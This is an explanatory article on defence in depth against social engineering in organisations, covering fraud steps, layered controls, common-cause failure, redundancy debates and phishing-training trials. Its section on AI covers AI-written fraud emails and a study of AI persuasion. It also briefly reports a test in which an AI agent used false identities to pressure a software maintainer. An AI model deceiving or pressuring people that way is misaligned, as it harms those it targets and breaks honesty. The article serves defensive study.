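# Defence in depth against social engineering in organisations

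## How deceiving an employee leads to a loss

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into an action that helps an attacker. It does not require a software flaw, because an employee already has a password, a door pass or the right to release a payment, and the attacker gets the employee to use it for them. The subject combines computer security with the much older field of fraud prevention, and some of its standard defences, such as the second signature on a large cheque, come from accounting.

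Phishing is the use of deceptive messages, usually emails, to get people to click a link, reveal a password or do something else harmful. A typical message warns that a mailbox is full and links to a copy of the company's sign-in page. Pretexting means deceiving someone through an invented situation or identity, often by phone. For example, a caller tells the IT help desk that she is a sales manager with a new phone and a client waiting, and asks for a password reset. Business email compromise is fraud in which criminals use a forged or hijacked business identity to redirect a payment or obtain data. For instance, a thief who controls a supplier's real mailbox sends the usual monthly invoice with a new bank account number.

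The categories overlap, since the thief often gets into the supplier's mailbox through a phishing email, but they call for different defences. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the American telecoms company, describes pretexting as building a trusted relationship through made-up scenarios. The full edition, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), adds that in phishing the attacker sends an email and waits for an answer, while in pretexting the attacker responds to the victim in real time. Staff can learn to check whether an email came from outside the company, but it is harder to teach a help desk when to refuse a request.

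### From contact to loss

The hijacked-supplier fraud has five steps, and something can stop it at each of them.

| Step | What happens | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The false invoice reaches a clerk in accounts | Mail filtering |
| Belief | The clerk takes the new bank details for genuine | The clerk's own judgement, with training behind it |
| Action | The clerk enters the new account number | A call to the supplier on a number already on file |
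| Use of the employee's authority | The payment system accepts the change, because the clerk has the right to make it | Narrower access rights, or a second person's approval |
| Loss | The bank sends the money | A delay, a transfer limit or a recall |

Everything in the right-hand column is a control, meaning a rule, mechanism or procedure that prevents, detects or limits harm. How well each control works depends on the attack. Mail filtering does little here because the email comes from the supplier's real account.

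Attempting an action is different from having the authority to complete it. If an intern with no payment rights believed the same email and tried to make the same change, the system would refuse it and there would be no loss. The attacker deceives the clerk in order to use the clerk's rights. This is also why the later controls matter so much, since they can work even when the clerk is completely convinced. However, a convinced clerk may weaken them by skipping the phone call or persuading the second approver.

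A fraud can still fail after the victim has sent the money, as a case in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows. (IC3 is the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects victims' reports.) In March 2025 a house buyer in Missouri fell for an email falsely claiming to be from a title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a bank account. FBI staff arranged a freeze on the account. In April a city government office in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million to business email compromise. The attacker had got through contact, belief, action and authority, but the office had wired the money to the same account. When the wire arrived, the receiving bank queried it with the sending bank, which issued a recall. The account's owner was also a fraud victim, who had been told to pass $1 million on to Hong Kong.

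### Why competent people are deceived

Attackers rely on cues that usually serve employees well, most obviously authority. An employee should normally carry out a request from the finance director, and a junior clerk who demands proof of identity from a director risks looking foolish. Urgency leaves less time for second thoughts and makes checking look like obstruction. Helpfulness matters most at a help desk, where staff are employed to help strangers with locked accounts.

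Routine may be the most underrated factor in these losses. In another FBI case, from August 2025, a group of people closing on a home wired over $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their attorneys. People buying a house expect to wire money, so the request itself gave them little reason for suspicion. Similarly, a clerk who pays four hundred genuine invoices a month reasonably assumes the next one is genuine too.

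Attackers also exploit divided attention. Verizon finds that they are turning to voice calls and other approaches through mobile phones, which catch people off guard during the workday. In simulated attacks, the median success rate by voice and text message was 40% higher, in relative terms, than by email. Only 35 campaigns used channels other than email, so the exact size of the difference deserves little weight.

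An employer cannot simply train these habits away, because it hired its staff for having them. Employees who lacked them would ignore directors, miss deadlines and fail to help locked-out colleagues. Training can teach people to notice particular warning signs, but its results vary a good deal.

### The scale, and what the figures measure

The FBI puts total reported losses from internet crime in 2025 at $20.877 billion. Business email compromise accounts for about $3.05 billion of that, from 24,768 complaints, and is the second most costly category after investment fraud. The average loss is roughly $123,000 per complaint, against about $1,100 for phishing and spoofing. A gap is expected because business email compromise targets people with the authority to pay. Some of the gap, however, comes from how the FBI classifies complaints. It gives each one a single crime type, so a phishing email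 that led to a diverted payment may well be counted as business email compromise. According to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026), most business email compromise frauds involved wire transfers.

Reported losses from business email compromise have not exploded. They were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024.

These figures cover only what victims report. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates true losses from online scams and crimes at over seven times the FBI's total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That multiple covers everything from romance fraud to cryptocurrency schemes, and there is no good reason to apply it to business email compromise alone. The $3 billion also includes losses to private individuals, such as the house buyers, because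 the FBI counts them in the same category as organisations.

Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, in a dataset running from October 2024 to November 2025. It found a human element in 62% of them and assigned 16% to its "social engineering" pattern. The human element means any unintentional human contribution, including plain mistakes, so the 62% is not the share of breaches that begin with a deceived employee, though people often quote it that way. DomainTools, a security vendor, relays the breakdown from the 2025 edition: abuse of credentials 32%, social actions such as phishing 23%, errors 14% and interaction with malware 7%, with some overlap between them. SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) notes that Verizon removed deliberate wrongdoing by insiders from the measure that year, so comparisons with editions before 2024 are misleading.

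The 16% covers only breaches, which Verizon defines as confirmed disclosures of data to an unauthorised party. A clerk who pays a false invoice may disclose no data, so the company can lose money without suffering a breach. The mix of cases also changes from year to year as contributors come and go, and for the 2026 edition Verizon expanded its bulk collection from public extortion and espionage campaigns. A change of a percentage point or two between editions therefore means very little.

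Neither dataset is much help for judging a control, because both consist mainly of attacks that at least partly succeeded. They rarely include attempts that failed because a clerk deleted the email or a payment system rejected the transfer, so they cannot show what fraction of attempts a given control stops.

### What AI changes for the deceiver

In 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned artificial intelligence, with losses of $893 million. Only 135 of these, with losses of about $30 million, concerned business email compromise. The bureau describes criminals using chat generators to write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, and cloned voices to request wire transfers. The count of 135 is probably too low, by an unknown amount, because it depends on victims mentioning AI, and a clerk cannot tell from one fluent email whether AI wrote it.

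Experiments give a better idea of what AI can do in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four, with 18,978 conversations in all. The team came mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, and first released the paper in June 2026. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI shifted their ratings 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

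AI's advantage over the human debaters seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second to write, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* describes earlier work with similar findings, in which including many facts mattered more than tailoring a message to its reader, although studies disagree about tailoring.

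The AI slowed to a human pace is arguably the relevant version for workplace fraud, because a supposed finance director who instantly sends a three-hundred-word reply would give himself away. At that pace, the AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, and participants rated it as more human-like than the fast version. A criminal could run many such conversations at once without recruiting and paying people who are good at them.

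Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over a control conversation. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by less than 7 pence. Perhaps more worrying for an employer, participants could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had made things up. The effects on attitudes mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the team asked again five to ten months later, but a fraudster needs a clerk to stay convinced only until the transfer goes through.

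It is uncertain how far this carries over to fraud, because the participants were paid volunteers discussing politics or giving away a pound they had just received, and none was handling an employer's money under an employer's rules. The study suggests that skilled, patient conversation is becoming easier to produce, which weakens any defence that depends on attackers being clumsy or few. It does not estimate how many more clerks will pay. Persuasion can also fail. In a UK AISI test in July 2026, an AI agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

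### Planning for some deceptions to succeed

If ordinary working habits leave people open to deception, and skilled deception is getting cheaper, an organisation should assume that some attempts will fool its staff. Planning for this is usually called defence in depth, which means arranging several controls so that the failure of one does not by itself cause serious harm.

Defence in depth is a military term. An army with a single line has nothing left when that line breaks, so commanders prepared further positions behind it and accepted that the enemy might take the front ones. Nuclear engineers adopted the idea for reactors. In 1996, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency set out a version with five levels, each there because the one before it might fail. The levels run from preventing abnormal operation, through detecting it and controlling accidents, to reducing the harm from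 radiation that has already escaped. The analogy with fraud is imperfect, because no enemy chooses which pump breaks down in a reactor, whereas a deceiver will look for one lie that defeats several controls together.

In computing, the classic statement is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. They gave eight design principles:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design simple enough to inspect.
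- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access against the rules.
- Open design: do not rely on attackers' ignorance of how the system works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- Least privilege: give each program and user only the access the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: minimise what users share and all depend on.
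- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of habit.

Saltzer and Schroeder added two ideas from physical security, which they thought fitted computers less well than their other design principles. Work factor compares the cost of beating a mechanism with the attacker's resources. Compromise recording means keeping reliable evidence that a breach has happened, sometimes in place of a costlier mechanism to prevent it.

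Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about computer systems, but they considered deceived people as well as faulty programs. They argued for separation of privilege because, when access requires two keys held by different people, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to get in. Their principle of least privilege limits the damage when something does go wrong. Their principle of psychological acceptability is a reason not to add too many controls, because staff who find a rule unbearable will find a way round it.

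Their fail-safe defaults concern only access. More broadly, a failsafe is a default, limit or delay that keeps harm small when other controls have failed. For example, a company might hold the first payment to any new account for a day. If a clerk believes a fraudulent invoice and the approver believes the clerk, the real supplier may still call to ask about the money before the payment goes out.

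## How layers of control combine, and why they fail together

Suppose a criminal sends the same phishing email to all 500 employees of a firm, and each has a 1% chance of acting on it. (The 1% is a round number for the arithmetic, and measured click rates vary widely.) The chance that nobody acts on the email is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 99.3%.

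Halving the individual rate to 0.5% would be a good result for a training programme, but the chance that at least one person falls for the email would still be 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. To reduce that chance to 50%, the firm would need an individual rate of about 0.14%, and to reduce it to 5%, a rate of about 0.01%. Training is still useful, since halving the rate cuts the expected number of people who fall for the email from five to two and a half.

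The calculation assumes that employees' responses are independent, but they are correlated because everyone reads the same email. As an extreme case, imagine that one phishing email in ten is convincing and fools 10% of its readers, while the other nine fool nobody. The average rate is still 1%, but a given email now has only a 10% chance of fooling anyone, and one that succeeds fools about 50 people. Assuming independence therefore overstates how often incidents happen and understates how severe they are. Even so, the chance that at least one of twelve such emails succeeds is 72%.

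### Multiplying the misses

Once someone believes a message, the firm's other controls get their turn. For a false invoice with a new bank account, say these controls are the clerk's own judgement, a phone call to the supplier and a second person's approval. A control misses an attempt when it lets the attempt through. The chance that all three miss is always:

P(clerk misses) × P(call misses, given that the clerk missed) × P(approver misses, given that both missed)

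If the controls are independent, the "given that" conditions make no difference, so the firm can multiply the ordinary miss rates. Three controls that each miss 10% then together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the firm pays one false invoice in every thousand.

Layers of control usually don't fail independently. The clerk stops the clumsy forgeries, so the approver sees mostly good ones, and an approver who would catch 90% of all forgeries catches a smaller share of those that reach her. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, draw on software reliability, where engineers had hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. They call claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, the versions' failures were quite strongly correlated, although systems that combined several versions were still much more reliable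 on average than a single version.

### When one cause defeats every layer

Common-cause failure is the failure of several controls together for one shared reason. Suppose that in 2% of cases a shared cause defeats all three of the firm's controls, and that each control still misses 10% overall. For any one control, that 10% consists of the 2% of cases with the shared cause, plus its ordinary misses in the other 98%. Call the ordinary miss rate r:

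0.02 + 0.98r = 0.10, so r = 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0816

In the other 98% of cases the three controls are independent, so all of them miss with probability r³, about 0.00054. Putting the two parts together:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

The three controls together miss about 2% of attempts, roughly twenty times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates. A firm that tested each control separately would not notice this, because each still misses exactly 10%.

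| Controls in place | Missed if independent | Missed with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

The fourth layer adds almost no protection. If the firm instead kept three controls and halved the shared cause to 1%, with each control still missing 10%, the total would fall to about 1.07%.

Reliability engineers have used much the same calculation for decades. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, credit the beta-factor model to K. N. Fleming, who introduced it in 1975. The model splits a component's failure rate λ into (1 − β)λ for independent failures and βλ for failures it shares with the other components, so β is the fraction of its failures that have a common cause. In the invoice example, β is 0.02 / 0.10, or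 20%. The split is the same even though the engineers count failures over time and the example counts misses per attempt. In their formula for two identical components, either of which can do the job alone, the independent part is squared and the shared part is not, so duplication reduces only the independent part.

A β of 20% is above the range in the IEC 61508 checklist, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which gives values between 0.5% and 10% depending on the type of component. It is within the range of an older checklist by Humphreys, from 1987, which runs from 0.1% to 30%. Bad procedures add more to β in Humphreys's checklist than any other factor, including poor separation, though the weights come from expert judgement. An office whose controls are mostly people following the same procedures could plausibly have a β near the top of that range, but this is a guess.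 The model is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every control, whereas a good lie might deceive the clerk and the approver but fail on the phone call.

### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered defences comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he looked at disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge. He distinguished active failures, front-line errors with an immediate effect, from latent failures, earlier decisions that cause no damage until something else triggers them. He argued that an accident needs a "trajectory of opportunity" through all the defences at once. He cited an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants, in which operators had initiated only about 8% of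 the root causes.

The Swiss cheese image came later. Each barrier is a slice, its weaknesses are holes, and harm occurs when the holes line up. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, one safety expert recalls a conference where six speakers in a row showed the diagram.

The idea of latent failures applies well to fraud. Suppose that two years ago, to save time, a manager let every clerk edit the phone numbers in the supplier file. Nothing goes wrong until a clerk believes an email saying that a supplier has moved offices, and updates its number. When a false invoice arrives the following month, a colleague calls the number on file to check it and reaches the criminal. Retraining the clerk who made the change would still leave every clerk able to edit the numbers.

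However, the Swiss cheese model has the same weakness as the reactor analogy, because it assumes that holes open and close at random and that nobody is looking for ones that line up. Drawing the slices separately also suggests that the holes in one are unrelated to the holes in the next, and the model gives no way to tell when they are related.

Probabilities are still useful against an attacker. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, the attacker may know exactly what he is doing, but the system's owner doesn't know who will attack, how or when. They add that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. The 2% in the example is the share of attempts that use the shared cause, and it can change because the criminals choose the attempts. If they learn which story beats all three controls and use it 20% of the time, the three controls together miss about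 20% of attempts.

### Shared causes in an office

To find shared causes, it helps to separate two things, as Rausand and Lundteigen do. The root cause is whatever starts the failure. The coupling factor is what the components have in common that exposes them all to it, such as the same staff, the same procedures, the same software or the same interface. In social engineering the root cause is usually a lie, and the coupling factors determine how many controls the lie gets past. Five are common enough in offices to look for by name:

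- One false story. The clerk believes that the supplier has changed banks, and says so when asking for approval. The approver is now judging whether the clerk is honest, and the clerk is.
- One identity system. If the same account opens a manager's email, the payment system and the chat tool in which staff confirm requests, a criminal who takes over that account can make a request and also confirm it.
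- One administrator. A person who can reset passwords, grant payment rights and edit the logs is a single target standing behind three controls.
- One screen. Two approvers looking at the same summary page both see the supplier's name and neither sees the account number.
- One deadline. On the last afternoon of the quarter, the clerk skips the phone call and the approver skips the attachment for the same reason.

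A firm can remove some of these fairly cheaply, for example by adding the account number to the approval page. Removing others is expensive or inconvenient, and a firm with one IT administrator may not be able to afford a second.

### The case against adding layers

So far an extra layer has looked useless at worst. Some writers on accidents think it can do harm.

The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory of "normal accidents" on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Accidents, Normal* describes systems that are interactively complex, so that small failures in different parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. In such systems an occasional serious accident is inevitable, however hard people try. Three Mile Island had four failures, including one in a newly installed safety device.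 The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

Any new safeguard can interact with existing ones in ways that make an organisation less safe. The example firm might set up an automatic email that asks suppliers to confirm any change of bank details. If a criminal controls a supplier's mailbox, they can click "confirm", and the approver, who might otherwise have phoned the supplier, may rely on that confirmation instead.

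I think Perrow's argument applies only partly to an accounts department, because most payments can wait until tomorrow, and that kind of slack is what he means by loose coupling. He also regards system accidents as rare compared with ordinary, preventable failures, among which he includes Bhopal and Chernobyl. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) recommends modular design, which confines a failure to the part where it occurs. This supports some controls, such as narrow access rights. His theory is a better argument against layers that feed one another information than against layers in general.

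After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards on nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons: additional guards may share a weakness with the existing ones, people shirk when they know that others are checking too, and people who feel safer take more risks. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers are the ones who prop the locked door open, which is a version of Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about unbearable rules.

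Shirking is the reason that matters most for approvals. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. He suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but the reviewers may just as well have shared a blind spot.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the value of adding guards depends heavily on how much each one reduces everyone's effectiveness. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards are otherwise independent, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and worthless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force is then most effective with five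 guards, at about 92%, and its effectiveness declines gently as more are added. With a multiplier of 0.95, effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there. Bunn found no public data on which curve is right. He also noted that a larger force can require two people for critical tasks, which a small one may be unable to do.

A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but it cannot supply the missing data either. Sagan's argument is best treated as a reason for an office to measure what second checkers catch before hiring a third.

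### Choosing layers that fail differently

Littlewood and Strigini offer a way to tell good additions from bad ones. For two controls, A and B, facing a mixture of attacks:

chance that both miss = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. It is zero if the controls are independent, and negative if each is good at catching what the other misses, which is better for the firm than independence.

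Suppose half the attempts on the example firm come by email and half by phone. Its mail filter misses 10% of the email attempts and all of the phone calls, so it misses 55% of attempts overall. The firm can afford one more control. It could buy a second mail filter with the same miss rates, or require staff to return any call about money using a number from the company directory. Assume that the call-back rule misses 10% of the phone attempts and all of the emails, which is also 55% overall, and that the controls miss independently within each type of attempt.

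Two filters together miss 1% of the emails and 100% of the calls, or 50.5% overall. The filter and the call-back rule together miss 10% of the emails and 10% of the calls, or 10% overall. Multiplying the average miss rates would have given 30.25% for either pair. A second filter adds almost nothing to the first, even though it performs as well as the call-back rule when each is tested alone.

This is why Littlewood and Strigini want miss rates for each type of attack, and why the two highest-ranked controls may not be the best pair. They describe three degrees of diversity. With separation, designers keep the controls away from common influences, for example by putting the approver in another team. With forced diversity, they make the controls work in different ways, so the approver might start from the signed contract instead of the clerk's email. With tailored diversity, they choose each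 layer to be strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others, so if convincing emails fool the clerk, the next control should not rely on email.

Their examples concern intrusion detection, and they admit that their results are rough. Diversity addresses the problem of shared weaknesses, but two very different checkers can still each rely on the other to catch problems. Diversity also reintroduces some of the complexity Perrow describes. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it is complicated and staff may make mistakes when maintaining it.

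A manager who doesn't know the layers' miss rates can still assess a proposed layer by asking which single deception would defeat both it and the layer before it. A fraudulent email can fool both the clerk and a second approver who reads the same email. A fake invoice can also defeat a confirmation call if the clerk dials the phone number printed on it. If the clerk calls a number already on file, the criminal needs a second deception, either to change the file beforehand or to fool whoever answers at the supplier. A cap on first payments to a new account limits the loss even when everyone believes the story, provided that the clerk and the approver cannot raise the cap themselves.

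## What staff can be relied on to notice and report

In the false-invoice example, the clerk's judgement was a single control that missed 10% of attempts. In practice, firms expect staff to do three things: spot a deception, refuse the request and report it. A person can do one and fail at another. A clerk may suspect that an email apparently from the finance director is fake but pay anyway, because refusing a director feels riskier. Her colleague may delete the same email without reporting it, which does nothing to protect other staff.

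Researchers know much more about how well staff spot phishing than about how well they report it or refuse fraudulent requests. Most studies send staff simulated phishing emails and count the clicks, which is a rough measure of spotting. A few also count reports. Refusal matters most in business email compromise, but hardly any field studies have measured it. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a study at a large company that had planned to include a fake request from its chief executive among the tests. The company cancelled that email because it caused too much confusion.

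### Why spotting gets worse at work

Suppose a skilled clerk handles 50 emails a day, or 1,000 in a working month, and one of the 1,000 is phishing. If she suspects 90% of phishing emails and only 1% of genuine ones (round numbers chosen for illustration), she will suspect about eleven emails in an average month, and ten of them will be genuine. Each false alarm takes up her time and may lead to an awkward phone call. She will probably become less suspicious and then miss more real attacks.

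Warnings can help staff notice phishing emails, at least while the warnings are rare. Lain and colleagues randomly divided 14,733 employees into three groups and followed them for 15 months. Employees who saw no warning on their simulated phishing emails clicked 3,964 times. Those who saw a short banner saying that the email looked suspicious clicked 1,427 times, and those who saw a longer banner listing the reasons clicked 1,289 times. The difference between the two banners was not significant.

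A reduction of about two-thirds is far larger than the average benefit of training in the hospital trial described below. However, the company put these banners only on its test emails, not on genuine mail that its filter flagged as suspicious. An ordinary filter flags plenty of genuine mail, and a clerk who sees the same banner on a supplier's invoice every week will soon stop reading it.

Security also competes with the work that staff are paid to do. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, interviewed 25 employees of a Swiss company, 20 of whom had failed at least two of three phishing tests. Most of those who kept failing could describe the usual signs of phishing. They blamed the volume of email and the pressure to get through it. One employee who had failed two tests was confident that they had "never received a real one" at work. The interviewees were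 volunteers, but their accounts suggest that inattention is a bigger problem than lack of knowledge, which is mostly what courses address.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

The best test of training so far comes from a hospital system in California. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023, covering 19,789 full-time employees. Each employee received one email a month, drawn from a set of ten lures, and failed by clicking the link. UC San Diego Health had randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups of about 3,950, which determined what they saw after a click:

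- Control: an error page that did not mention phishing.
- Generic static: a page of general advice.
- Generic interactive: a question-and-answer exercise about an example email.
- Contextual static: advice marked on the email the person had just clicked.
- Contextual interactive: an exercise about that same email.

On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, the researchers estimated that the odds of failing were 9.5% lower with training. With so many employees, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the effect is small. UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, rounds the 1.7-point difference to 2%, meaning percentage points.

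The choice of lure mattered far more. Average failure rates ranged from 1.8% for an Outlook password reset to 30.8% for a supposed change in vacation policy.

| Lure | Untrained group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
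| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

A firm could therefore appear to cut its failure rate by 90% by sending emails that are easier to spot. Resisting one lure was also a poor predictor of resisting the next. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked, and by the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once.

All staff also had to take an online security course every year. Those who had finished it within the past month failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This is weaker evidence than the trial because there was no untrained group to compare them with.

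The benefit was small partly because the training reached few people. Only staff who clicked saw a training page, and about 10% clicked in a typical round. Depending on the type of page, between 37% and 51% of visits ended immediately, and more than three-quarters lasted under a minute. Staff completed only 24% of the sessions. They were just as likely to finish a repeat session as a first one, so the researchers doubt that people had simply grown tired of the training.

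Staff who completed an interactive training session had 19% lower odds of failing a later phishing test than colleagues who were given interactive training but didn't finish it. If those who didn't finish had a 10% chance of failing, those who finished would have about an 8% chance. But staff chose whether to finish, and those who conscientiously answer every question may be more careful with email anyway.

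Ho and colleagues reply that such careful people should also do better after finishing a static page, but they did not. Each additional static session someone completed was associated with about 18% higher odds of failing. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because finishing an exercise takes more effort than scrolling down a page and so may pick out a more careful group. To find out, an employer would have to randomly assign some staff to finish the exercise.

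### Why the studies disagree

Earlier, Lain and colleagues had found that training made things worse. Half of the 14,733 employees in their study were sent to an advice page, which they could ignore, if they fell for a test. That half went on to type in a password or enable a malicious attachment 2,730 times, against 2,155 times in the half that got no page. The page may have reassured people too much. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered it said that it had made them feel safe, and some may have thought that the company had just blocked a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

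The 2024 follow-up was designed to separate the effect of training content from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. Over about six weeks, 4,554 employees each received three test emails. Some of those who failed saw a training page. Others got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of those who got neither fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7% of those who got only the training page and 1.5% of those who got only the warning.

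Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from reminding people about phishing, since a warning without a lesson worked about as well as a lesson. This fits with the interviews, in which almost nobody had read the page. But the 7.9% was only ten people, and the 0.7% was one. Compulsory training for those who failed twice made no detectable difference, but so few people failed twice that only a large effect would have shown up.

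A reminder that fades would also help explain why the first study found no benefit, because its eight emails were spread over 15 months.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested compulsory training at an American financial technology firm, which staff took before any phishing email arrived. One group watched lectures, another also did exercises, and a control group had no training until the study was over. Each of the 12,511 participants then received one test email. The trained staff clicked 10.5% of the time and the untrained 9.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in San Diego, the type of email affected click rates more than training did, with rates rising from 7.0% for easy lures to 15.0% for hard ones.

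The title claims more than the data can support. The control group had only 462 people, about 45 of whom clicked, so the margin of error on the comparison is nearly three percentage points either way. A benefit as small as the one in San Diego could easily go undetected. There was also a hint that training helped more with the hardest emails than with the easy ones. Rozema and Davis call that interaction non-significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Perhaps 170 untrained people received a hard email, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

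Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied how staff at a large research university behaved after clicking on a test email. Their records covered 17 campaigns between June 2016 and February 2020, with 192,840 emails sent to 19,341 staff. Those who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not.

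Most of that gap exists because some people are consistently more likely to click than others. After adjusting for this, the team estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on the method of adjustment. They suspect that a harmless click followed by a friendly page teaches people that clicking is safe. The increase almost vanished when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited and urged the reader to report such messages.

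These are estimates from statistical models of old records. Everyone who clicked saw some kind of page, so the data cannot show what would have happened without one. The university did not randomise the page designs either, and the campaigns differed in other ways.

Other researchers have reported clear benefits. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European company through 2024. Anyone who fell for a test had to finish a short course before going back to work, and successful attacks halved within six months. The compulsory course avoided the main practical weakness of the San Diego programme, where most people closed the page.

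Tóth and colleagues do not describe an untrained group, and their email templates fooled between 0% and 36% of recipients, so a change in the mix of emails could by itself produce a large rise or fall in the share fooled. Most staff also take their holidays in July and August, when they answer less email. The programme may well have worked, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from these other changes.

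The same problem affects some older field studies that Ho and colleagues review, in which click rates fell over time with no proper control group. Laboratory studies often have one and tend to find that training works. In one of them, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material, while half of the San Diego sessions ended within ten seconds. Both results can be right because people learn from the material if they study it, which most employees do not do.

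Training as most firms deliver it probably helps a little, mostly by reminding people that phishing exists. Compulsory interactive training might do better, but nobody has shown this in a large randomised trial. Even if training halved the click rate, the 500-person firm would still have a 92% chance that somebody falls for a given email.

### One report can protect everyone else

The more employees a firm has, the more likely it is that someone will miss a phishing email, but also that someone will report it. If each of the 500 employees has just a 1% chance of reporting the email, the chance that at least one of them does is 99.3%. A single report, if it arrives early enough, lets the security team protect the other employees by deleting the email from every inbox and blocking the fake site.

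The first study by Lain and colleagues gives the best figures on staff reporting. The company in the study gave about 21,000 staff a reporting button in their email program. Around 10% of the reports of test emails arrived within five minutes, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one report would very probably arrive within five minutes.

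That last claim holds only at the top of the range. If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, 25 reports give a 93% chance of at least one early warning, but 8 reports give only 57%. With 8 reports, the chance rises to about 94% within half an hour. Reporting also varied by type of computer use. Office staff who used computers all day reported 22% of the test emails, while staff who mainly used one specialised program, such as a shop's sales system, reported under 8%.

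The reports were fairly accurate. About 68% were of phishing or other malicious email, or 79% if spam counts as correct. An automatic system checked each report first, leaving the IT department about one and a half emails a day to judge by hand. Staff reported at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. In the last five months, their reports helped identify 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

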